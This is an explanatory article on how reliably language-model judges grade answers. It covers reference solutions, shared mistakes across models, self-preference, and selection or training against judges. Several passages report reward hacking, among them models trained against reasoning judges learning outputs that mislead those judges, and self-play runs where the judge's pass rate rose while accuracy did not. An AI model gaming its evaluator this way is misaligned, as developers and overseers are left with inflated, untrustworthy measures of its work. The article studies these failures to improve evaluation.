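Judges can still mark correct answers wrong when they have a perfect solution. On the 652 physics answers that human graders gave full marks, the average of the five judges' marks had an error of 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with the official one. The official solution therefore helped only on answers with mistakes.

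The extreme cases show this. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that humans had marked zero. With the official solution, that number fell to 2, but the number of answers that humans had marked fully correct and all five judges marked zero rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the official solution gives the judges a stricter template to match. The increase from 9 to 12 is too small to establish that, but there is no sign that the solution reduced these errors.

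One of these questions asks how much longer, in yards, a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The textbook answer is 9.4. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361, which is more exact, but all five judges gave that answer zero. Other rejected answers explained a physical process soundly but not in the words the judges expected. Such cases need a more tolerant comparison, since the judge already has the right solution.

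A strong judge doesn't necessarily make this kind of error often. *Cliff* (2026), which trains a model on a judge's report of the first mistake in each solution, states that its judge rarely rejected a correct solution. It also reports that the judge accepted incorrect solutions in about 10% of cases, but it explains some of these by saying that the automatic checker had accepted flawed reasoning, which only makes sense if the judge had rejected those solutions. The paper may have the two kinds of error mixed up, so it is weak evidence that strong judges rarely reject correct answers.

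### Questions with several right answers

Some of the physics questions require an estimate. One is how many books a library holds, given 3,500 square metres of floor, shelves eight high, corridors 1.5 metres wide and books 4 centimetres thick. With bookcases 25 centimetres deep, the answer is about 400,000 if they stand in single rows and about 700,000 if they stand back to back. The textbook's answer is 600,000. All five judges gave zero to an estimate that the human markers had accepted. Such estimates differ in value, so converting units or notation will not make them match.

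In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared how well Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a task with one right answer and a task with many. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

The task with one right answer used factual questions from the HaluEval dataset. The judge scored 0.645 when it saw only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 when it also saw a text containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it saw a reference answer instead of that text. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct candidate repeats the reference and is easy to approve. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the text (85.0%).

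The task with many right answers was summarizing news articles. The judge had to flag sentences in a summary that misreported the article, and the reference was a correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

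Giving the judge a correct reference along with the article more than doubled the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors. The judge also caught 93% of the real errors, up from 84%, but this didn't make up for the extra false flags. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed a bridge and damaged a school. The reference mentions only the school, and the candidate mentions the bridge. The sentence about the bridge is true, but a judge that relies on the reference marks it as an error because the reference doesn't support it.

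This result comes from one dataset and one judge, though Kumar and colleagues repeated both conditions that included the reference summary and got nearly identical scores. They say they predicted the harm, but the record of their predictions is private, so outsiders can't yet check it. The experiment also used references written by people. A summary written by the judge should cause the same problem, even if it were flawless, because the judge would still have to choose which facts to include.

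A judge may also form its own answer without being asked. When Kumar and colleagues hid the question from the judge on HaluEval, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, though they had expected grading to get worse. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the judge to think of its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a judge that isn't told to solve the question first may still compare answers with its own.

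## Wrong answers accepted because the judge makes the same mistake

A judge with a wrong solution also accepts candidate answers that repeat its mistake. This is most likely when the question has a wrong answer that tempts both the judge and the candidate's author.

### A question with a tempting wrong answer

A driver covers 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The outward journey takes two hours and the return takes one, so the driver covers 120 km in three hours, and the average speed for the whole trip is 40 km/h. The tempting wrong answer is 45 km/h, which is halfway between the two speeds.

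Current models would probably get this right. But suppose a weaker judge answers 45 on 70% of its attempts, 40 on 25% and something else on the rest, and the candidate's author has the same tendencies. The judge solves the question without seeing the candidate's answer and writes that the average of 30 and 60 is 45. The candidate's answer is also 45, for the same reason. Neither copied the other, so the match looks like independent confirmation.

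When the two solvers agree, they are wrong almost nine times out of ten. Both give the wrong answer, 45, in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and both give the correct answer, 40, in only about 6%. Having the judge solve the question many times and take its most common answer would make the problem worse, because that answer would nearly always be 45.

On an equally hard question whose wrong answers spread evenly over 30 values, each solver is again right 25% of the time. Both solvers are right in about 6% of cases and give the same wrong answer in about 2%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 77% of the time, although neither solver is more accurate than before.

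Language models make some of the same mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text, which includes common human misconceptions. Some developers also train one model on the output of another. The overlap in mistakes is greatest when a model judges its own answer.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, reported early that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are systematically correlated. Kim and colleagues measured this correlation on a large scale. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both had answered wrongly. This rate is the $m$ in the earlier formulas, measured on answers.

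On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If models picked evenly among the wrong options, the rate would be 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if models picked evenly.

When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option more often if they were more accurate models. According to the paper's regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Being from the same company raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

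Better models may agree more often in their errors even if they don't think more alike. A strong model fails mainly on questions with the most tempting wrong options, so two strong models make fewer scattered errors on which their answers would differ. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing an error.

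Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This amounts to having the judge solve each question without seeing the other model's answer, then accept that answer if it matches its own. Judges tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, which gave more wrong answers that could match the judge's mistakes. They tended to understate the accuracy of stronger models, which were more often right where the judge was wrong. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

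When models are wrong, they can agree even more often in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models had erred independently, a vote among 15 fairly accurate ones would almost always have been right.

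*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) connected shared answers to judging. Its similarity measure, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa but compares the options that two models choose, using the probabilities they give to each option. CAPA's chance level is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 76%, their score is 0.5.

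Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as correct or wrong, without a reference. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with a partial correlation between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

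A judge's bias toward models similar to itself could come from shared mistakes or from shared knowledge. If the judge also knows the answers to the questions a model gets right, it will wrongly reject fewer of that model's answers. Similar models may also write in a similar style, which the judge may favor. We can't tell from the correlations how much of the bias comes from accepting wrong answers.

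### Shared verdicts are a different measurement

Two judges can also make the same mistake about a piece of work even if neither solves anything. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this kind of overlap in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared verdicts on 5,003 pairs of a text and a grading criterion, such as the grammar of a learner's essay on a five-level scale, and used human ratings as the standard.

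Two of the judges, Jev and Decider, were "decision models", which return probabilities for the permitted verdicts and write no text. The other three were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each decision model, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and checked whether the language models gave the same wrong verdict. To account for a general tendency to give low marks, they based the expected rate of agreement on how often each language model gave that verdict to other texts with the same criterion and human label.

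| Measurement | What the models share | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | wrong answers | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | wrong answers | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev's confident errors | wrong verdicts | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Decider's confident errors | wrong verdicts | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The last two rows cover only selected errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its verdict 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six datasets and 9 points more often on the seventh. Some of these errors are debatable, because on the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Similar training could also explain part of the overlap, because Decider's training code uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label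 synthetic examples.

These figures suggest that a second judge will often miss what the first one missed. They can't be used as an estimate of $m$, because they don't measure how often a judge's own solution would match a wrong candidate.

### When the judge grades its own model's answers

If the same model writes the candidate answer and solves the question blind, a matching rule accepts each answer as often as the model tends to give it. In the driving example, an answer of 45 passes 70% of the time and an answer of 40 only 25%. If the software also turns off random sampling and uses the same prompt for both calls, the judge should reproduce the candidate's answer and accept every candidate.

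A judge that decides the verdict itself may also favor its own text, which is called self-preference. This is reasonable when its answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the justified cases from the harmful ones by using mathematics problems (MATH500), factual questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), all of which have checkable answers.

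Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers looked at pairs where exactly one answer was correct and the judge chose its own, and counted how often that choice was right. On MATH500, the figure was about 97% for the two strongest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, so their preference for their own answers was mostly justified.

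Harmful self-preference is how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, and stronger models generally had higher rates on both tests. But these figures weight all seven opponents equally, including weak models that were seldom right where Qwen was wrong. Against GPT-4o, Qwen chose its own wrong answer 53% of the time on MATH500 and 21% on MMLU.

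In those runs the judge had to give its verdict immediately, so it could not solve the problem first. Chen and colleagues also let judges reason first, and tested reasoning models built on the same base models. The table shows harmful self-preference for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judges.

| Test | Immediate verdict | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
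| MMLU | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| MBPP+ | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because the reasoning model graded its own answers, which were wrong on different questions. Still, the pattern makes sense, because more work can uncover a slip in a calculation or a program but can't easily correct a fact the model has learned wrongly. A fresh solution should therefore help most with slips and least with misconceptions.

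### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may recognize and favor its own text, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and left the better answer in place. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship doesn't explain its original votes.

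They reran four earlier experiments in this way, using 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, votes for the replacement accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

Judges differ widely around this average. The next table shows, for each judge, the average probability it gave to its own wrong answers and how much higher this was than the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers.

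| Judge | Test | Vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over others' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | MATH500 | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 43.2% | 0.9 points |

Gemma shows almost no self-preference, but about a third of Qwen's remains on both tests. The paper reports an average reduction of 98.8% on MATH500. Several judges had reductions of more than 100% because they favored other models' wrong answers over their own, and these offset the smaller reductions of judges like Qwen in the average. Qwen's MATH500 result is based on only 20 cases, however.

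The replacement answer can be wrong in a different way, so an excess might mean that the judge accepts its own mistake as correct. Another analysis used only replacements with the same final answer as the judge's. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, Llama-3.3-70B still gave its own version 13 points more, Qwen2.5-32B 12 and Qwen2.5-72B 8. The other eight judges showed no excess. For those three large models, something in the text itself seems to matter, such as its style or line of argument.

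Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict removes the excess, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-14B showed no excess on MATH500 without reasoning, but an excess of 18 points with it. On MMLU, reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's excess from 23 points to 10.

In both experiments, the judge compared an old answer of its own with a correct one, and the prompts asked only which was better. It wasn't asked to write a fresh solution. If a judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate and a rule then checks whether their answers match, a preference for its own style can't affect the verdict, but a mistake it shares with the candidate still has its full effect. If the judge reads the candidate and uses its own solution as a reference, both can affect the verdict, because the candidate may resemble the reference in wording as well as in result.

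### Testing for shared mistakes

We can test whether a judge accepts wrong answers *because* they repeat its own mistake by checking whether it accepts those that match its own wrong answer more often than those that don't. The test needs questions with verified answers and has four steps.

1. The judge solves each question several times in calls that don't contain a candidate. Keep the questions on which it usually gives the same wrong answer.
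2. For each of these, collect one wrong candidate with the judge's answer and one with a different wrong answer. Other models should write both, so that self-preference plays no part.
3. The judge grades both candidates with the procedure under test. If that procedure uses a self-generated reference, supply the wrong solution from the first step.
4. The same judge grades both candidates holistically, without a reference.

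The fourth step is necessary because the judge's mistake may be tempting. Even a judge that hasn't worked out the average speed would find an answer of 45 more believable than 52. Holistic grading shows how much of the gap comes from this difference in plausibility.

Here is an invented result for 200 questions:

| Procedure | Accepted, same mistake | Accepted, different mistake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
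| Self-generated reference | 150 (75%) | 60 (30%) | 45 points |
| Holistic judgment | 110 (55%) | 70 (35%) | 20 points |

The judge's own solution adds 25 points to the gap. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points for each gap and about 13 for the difference between them, so this result would be fairly clear. If the two gaps had been equal, the judge's solution would not have been the cause of its false acceptances, and leniency or candidate anchoring would be more likely explanations.

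The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much damage shared mistakes do, because they may be rare. Write $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ for the two acceptance rates under the procedure being tested, and $A_{\text{solved}}$ for the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts on questions it solved correctly. Then

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = s_0\,A_{\text{solved}} + (1-s_0)\bigl[m\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{diff}}\bigr]$$

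With a strict matching rule, $A_{\text{same}}$ is 1 and the other two rates are 0, which gives the earlier formula, $(1-s_0)\,m$. The gap is then 100 points by construction, so measuring $s_0$ and $m$ is enough without running the test.

The same-answer analysis by Roytburg and colleagues gives a rough idea of how judges behave when they don't solve first. Averaged over the eleven judges, the excess for the judge's own answer was close to zero, whether compared with replacements that had the same wrong answer or with all wrong replacements. By that measure, judges didn't favor other models' answers for repeating their own mistake. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, and a gap is most likely when judges have their own solution in view, which these judges did not.

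Finding wrong answers that differ from the judge's own wrong answer may be the hardest part. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so when the judge is wrong, every wrong candidate matches it and there is nothing to compare. On questions like those about Colombian law, where most failing models choose the same option, a researcher may need to sample many answers to find a different wrong one.

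## What happens when answers are selected or trained against the judge

In a benchmark, a wrong answer that repeats the judge's mistake counts as one false acceptance. When the judge's grades are used to select answers, that wrong answer is kept, and when they are used for training, the model learns to write more answers like it.

### Selection finds what the judge accepts

Suppose a model answers the triangle question with 3 half the time, 0 a fifth of the time and 6 the rest of the time. A blind judge that computed 0 accepts one answer in five on average. If the developer samples 16 answers and keeps one that the judge accepts, the chance of ending up with a 0 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The judge rejects the eight or so correct answers in the sample. If it had computed 3, the developer would almost certainly have kept a 3.

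With enough samples, best-of-N under a strict matching rule returns the judge's own answer, and its accuracy approaches the judge's solve rate. For a question with a short final answer, the developer could skip the sampling and submit the judge's answer with about the same accuracy. Selection is more useful when a candidate contains something the judge's answer lacks, such as a clear explanation.

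A holistic judge has no fixed answer to converge on, but its errors also show up on hard questions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that an answer that passes only after many failed attempts is more likely to be a false acceptance. If a judge accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, 6% of accepted answers are wrong when one attempt in four passes, and 63% are wrong when one in 32 passes. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers for the paper also found more false acceptances on questions that had needed more attempts.

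Selecting from a small number of samples is fairly safe. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), with $N$ samples, false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most $N$ times the average false acceptance rate. At a rate of 1%, that limit is 4 percentage points for four samples and 16 for sixteen. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers the case where the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is four times the reward for accepting a correct one. In that case, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models it examined, even if sampling took no compute.

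### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou tested selection on 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each, a judge chose among them, and hidden unit tests showed which ones worked. Zhou measured the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests.

When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs holistically, the gap grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 when choosing among sixteen. The share that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, so the gap grew mainly because the chosen programs received higher scores from the judge.

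Zhou then had judges commit to their own solution before scoring the same programs. As a further check, some judges had to write a complete, runnable program. The table shows the gap after selection among sixteen programs.

| Judge | Holistic judgment | Commit-first | Commit-first, runnable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | no figure | 0.308 | no figure |
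| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | no figure | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Zhou concludes that committing first hurts a judge whose own solutions are mostly wrong and helps every larger judge. This is the expected direction, but only the 1.7B and 8B judges have a holistic figure for comparison. The 8B judge clearly improved, by 0.151 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.237). The 1.7B judge got worse by 0.049, but this figure has no interval and is smaller than the margin of error on the 8B judge's change, so it could be noise.

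The 8B judge also shows that a judge can estimate a model's average accuracy correctly and still overstate the quality of the answers it picks. After it committed first, its gap on single programs was zero because its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out. But the gap was 0.227 when it picked from sixteen programs, because selection keeps the false acceptances and discards the false rejections.

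A judge can shrink the gap by accepting fewer programs, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the programs are better. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.106 with a strict prompt that made it reject nearly everything.

### Gozel's coding experiment

Gozel ran a longer search that produced 96 programs over twelve rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs for a small Python task, an evaluator scored them, and the best two served as the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from unit tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which used the documented G-Eval set-up from the DeepEval framework. A second set of tests, which the search never used, measured whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program as falsely approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed these hidden tests.

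Gozel then repeated the search with a judge that solved each task once, blind, and compared all the candidates with that solution. Four tasks went through both procedures. On two of them, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, so the judge had no incorrect programs to approve. The table shows the other two.

| Task | Judge | Falsely approved out of 96 (two runs) | Hidden tests passed at the end |
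|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | G-Eval | 90 and 93 | 0.667 in both runs |
| Merging intervals | own solution first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Parsing durations | G-Eval | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Parsing durations | own solution first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 in one run, 0.667 in the other |

The interval task was to write a function that merges overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. The judge found the responsible line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge graded against its own solution, which was correct, the false approvals disappeared.

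On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests. False approvals increased in both runs. One run settled at 0.667, the same score as the judge's solution, while the evaluator reported 0.99. Gozel concludes that solving first only moves the anchor that a search can exploit from the candidate to the judge's answer.

The mechanism is plausible, but the matching score is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The hidden set for this task had three tests, so any program that failed exactly one would score 0.667. The interval runs with the G-Eval judge also ended at 0.667. The evidence would be stronger if the final programs failed the same test as the judge's solution, on the same inputs.

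Each procedure was also run only twice. If solving first made no difference on the duration task, both of its runs would still come out worse than both G-Eval runs one time in six. The interval result is more convincing because the change was large and the reason is visible in the programs. The study used one program writer and judges from one family, and Gozel, who has a commercial interest in the subject, calls it a controlled demonstration rather than a survey.

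### Can three attempts predict the outcome?

Gozel also proposes a cheap check to run before adopting the procedure. The judge solves each task three times, and hidden tests grade its solutions. The check took twelve calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Task | Opus 4.8 solved | Haiku 4.5 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
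| Parsing durations | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Gozel's claim that the test predicted where solving first would help and where it would backfire holds for Opus on the duration task, but not for the interval task. By that test, a judge that failed two of three attempts on the interval task should have been a bad choice, but it removed every false approval in both runs.

The outcome of each run depended on a single solution, which the judge wrote at the start and used for all 96 candidates. If Opus solved the interval task a third of the time, the chance of a correct solution in both runs was one in nine. Opus may have been lucky, or its true solve rate may have been higher, since three attempts are too few to estimate it well. A judge that solves a task 70% of the time will succeed at most once in three attempts about 22% of the time. Gozel began recording the judge's solutions only after the first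 of these runs, so we can't check whether the solution in that run was correct.

Haiku's result doesn't help much either, because there was little to improve. It solved the interval task every time and approved no wrong programs when it solved first, but with the ordinary G-Eval prompt it had falsely approved only 4 of 96. Haiku is still a counterexample to the idea that the more expensive model is the safer judge, since some of Opus's own solutions made the same mistake about touching intervals and none of Haiku's did.

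The idea behind the test is sound because, under strict matching, the judge's solve rate limits its false acceptance rate. But the test needs more attempts, and it needs tasks with trustworthy answers. A developer who had such answers for every task could grade with them directly, so the test is most useful on a sample that represents a larger set of tasks without answers.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

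Unlike selection, training uses the judge's verdicts to change the model that writes the answers. Zhou studied this through self-play, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and scored them holistically. Where it accepted one answer and rejected another, training made the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one.

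After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the full test set had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy had barely changed, going from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge was accepting far more wrong answers.

The judge was poor for this purpose even before training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers, and since most answers were wrong, only about 28% of those it accepted were correct. In the run with the smallest effect, training lowered that share to about 21%. This decline would have been hard to notice during training, when the only visible number was the pass rate, which was rising.

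When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true answers, the gap between judged and true accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the training algorithm didn't cause the problem. Judges that the model hadn't trained against also accepted more of the new wrong answers, with the rate rising from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. When Zhou instead trained the model against a panel of three judges that all had to accept an answer, the panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%.

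With blind solving as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, which puts the true rate of such errors below about 1%. Accuracy also stayed flat, but that doesn't show that a reward from blind solving can't teach a model anything. Training was short and didn't let the model reason, and even rewarding it with the true answers raised accuracy by only 0.03.

Suppressing the model's reasoning also gave an unusual advantage to the blind judge, which was allowed to reason. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the model solved 21%. When Zhou let the model reason as it wrote, its accuracy started at 0.76 to 0.88, and holistic self-play opened a gap of only 0.086 to 0.125. Both the large harm and the near-perfect remedy therefore occurred when the judge was much better at solving the problems than the model it graded. Developers training a model on problems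 at the edge of its ability usually don't have such a judge.

Results varied more in a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as writer and holistic judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no gain in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. With Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the false acceptance rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs Zhou tried.

A judge can't check answers by solving blind when a task has no single right answer, and more reasoning by the judge may not make up for this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions and used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard judge. Models trained against judges that didn't reason scored higher and higher with their own judge but eventually lower with the standard judge. Models trained against reasoning judges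 scored very well with both, but the researchers found that they had learned to write outputs that misled judges, including gpt-oss-120b. One of these models, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, beat its baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Majority-vote training shows what can happen when the judge and the writer are equally capable. The model answers each question several times, the software treats the most common answer as the answer key, and answers that match it earn a reward. The same model is both writer and judge, and its answers must strictly match a reference it generated itself.

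Training against the judge can fail completely. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the average reward of Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model had learned to answer "1" to almost every question, which was correct about 2.4% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on AIME25, a set of competition problems on which the majority votes were nearly all wrong from the start. The model's answers came to agree with each other almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell to zero.

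*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a wrong majority answer reinforces itself. The answer earns the reward, so the model gives it more often, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply as questions get harder.

The runaway loop needs an answer key that changes along with the model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested training against a fixed set of majority answers from the untrained model. Training was much more stable than with changing votes, and performance was about as good. A judge that solves each question once and keeps that answer should also avoid the loop, but it will keep rewarding any mistakes in its stored answers.

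### Which mistakes training multiplies

On a single question, a wrong key points training in the wrong direction. Rad and colleagues model this with Youden's index, $J$, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, it changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors by the judge only slow this down. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose or fell on either side of zero as predicted.

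A strict-matching judge that has the wrong answer accepts no correct candidates and a share $m$ of the wrong ones, so $J = -m$ on that question. The triangle judge that computed 0 has $J = -0.4$. A judge can have a high average index and still have a negative one on every question where it makes the same mistake as the model.

However, training on one question also changes a model's output on others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions. A wrong key therefore does little damage unless the errors on many questions push the model the same way.

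The researchers tested this by corrupting the true labels of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers and comparing the direction of the resulting training step with the correct one, using a cosine where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave an estimated cosine of 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length gave 0.29. The errors in majority votes behaved like the random ones.

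This explains how a model can improve on questions where its own key is wrong. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems that were not part of the training. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 answers became right. On the full test of 500 problems, training on majority votes raised majority accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on the true key raised it to 84.5%. The runs were short and used one model, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than purely random ones would.

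In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same flawed checker to train a model and to select among answers, then compared the results. Hou used a small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, and questions from GSM8K. In the table, 100% is the gain a perfect checker would bring.

| Checker | Gain kept in selection among 32 | Gain kept in training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 57% | 91% and 106% |
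| Checks only the answer's format | about 0% | 30% and 16% |

Random flips hurt selection because wrong answers outnumber correct ones on hard questions. If 2 of 32 answers are correct, a checker with 10% flips accepts on average 1.8 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, and the final answer is chosen from these. Training averages over many answers and questions, so random flips shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers but don't change its sign. The format checker's error was consistent rather than random, and the model learned to use the format in 97% of its answers by the end of training.

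*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that random errors in the verdicts did little harm in training for programming. The best average test score was 0.892 when the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes the verdicts uninformative. Training at 30% therefore kept about four fifths of the advantage that 5% had over 50%, though each score comes from essentially one random seed.

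These results suggest that training amplifies only some of a judge's errors. Isolated arithmetic slips probably mostly cancel out, but errors caused by a misconception don't, because they repeat. For example, a judge that averages speeds will reward that faulty method on every journey problem in the training set.

A judge's own mistakes also differ from random flips because they depend on the question. *Checking the Checkers* derives the effect of errors on the expected reward by assuming that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A judge that grades by its own solution violates this assumption, because it gets every verdict right when its solution is correct and rejects every correct answer when its solution is wrong.

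*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer, as a judge with the same weaknesses might. Training was fairly robust to this overall, but the effect depended on the model and the subject. On MATH, a Llama model earned nearly the same training reward regardless of how many answers were wrong, which indicates that it learned the wrong answers about as readily as the right ones.

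## Choosing and checking a grading procedure

Four questions can help a developer narrow the choice of grading procedure. Is there one right answer? Can the judge check an answer without solving the problem? How often does the judge solve such problems? Which is worse, a false acceptance or a false rejection? It makes sense to ask them in this order because the first two answers are often enough to choose a procedure without measuring the judge's solve rate.

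### Is there one right answer?

Solving first works best when a question has one right answer that a program can recognise. Kumar and colleagues found that a program comparing outputs with an answer key was the most precise check they measured. Blind solving makes the same comparison, but the key is the judge's own answer, which is sometimes wrong.

When a task has many good answers, holistic judgment is the better starting point, but the judge still has to know the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had judges assess safety without a reference and found them more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on financial advice.

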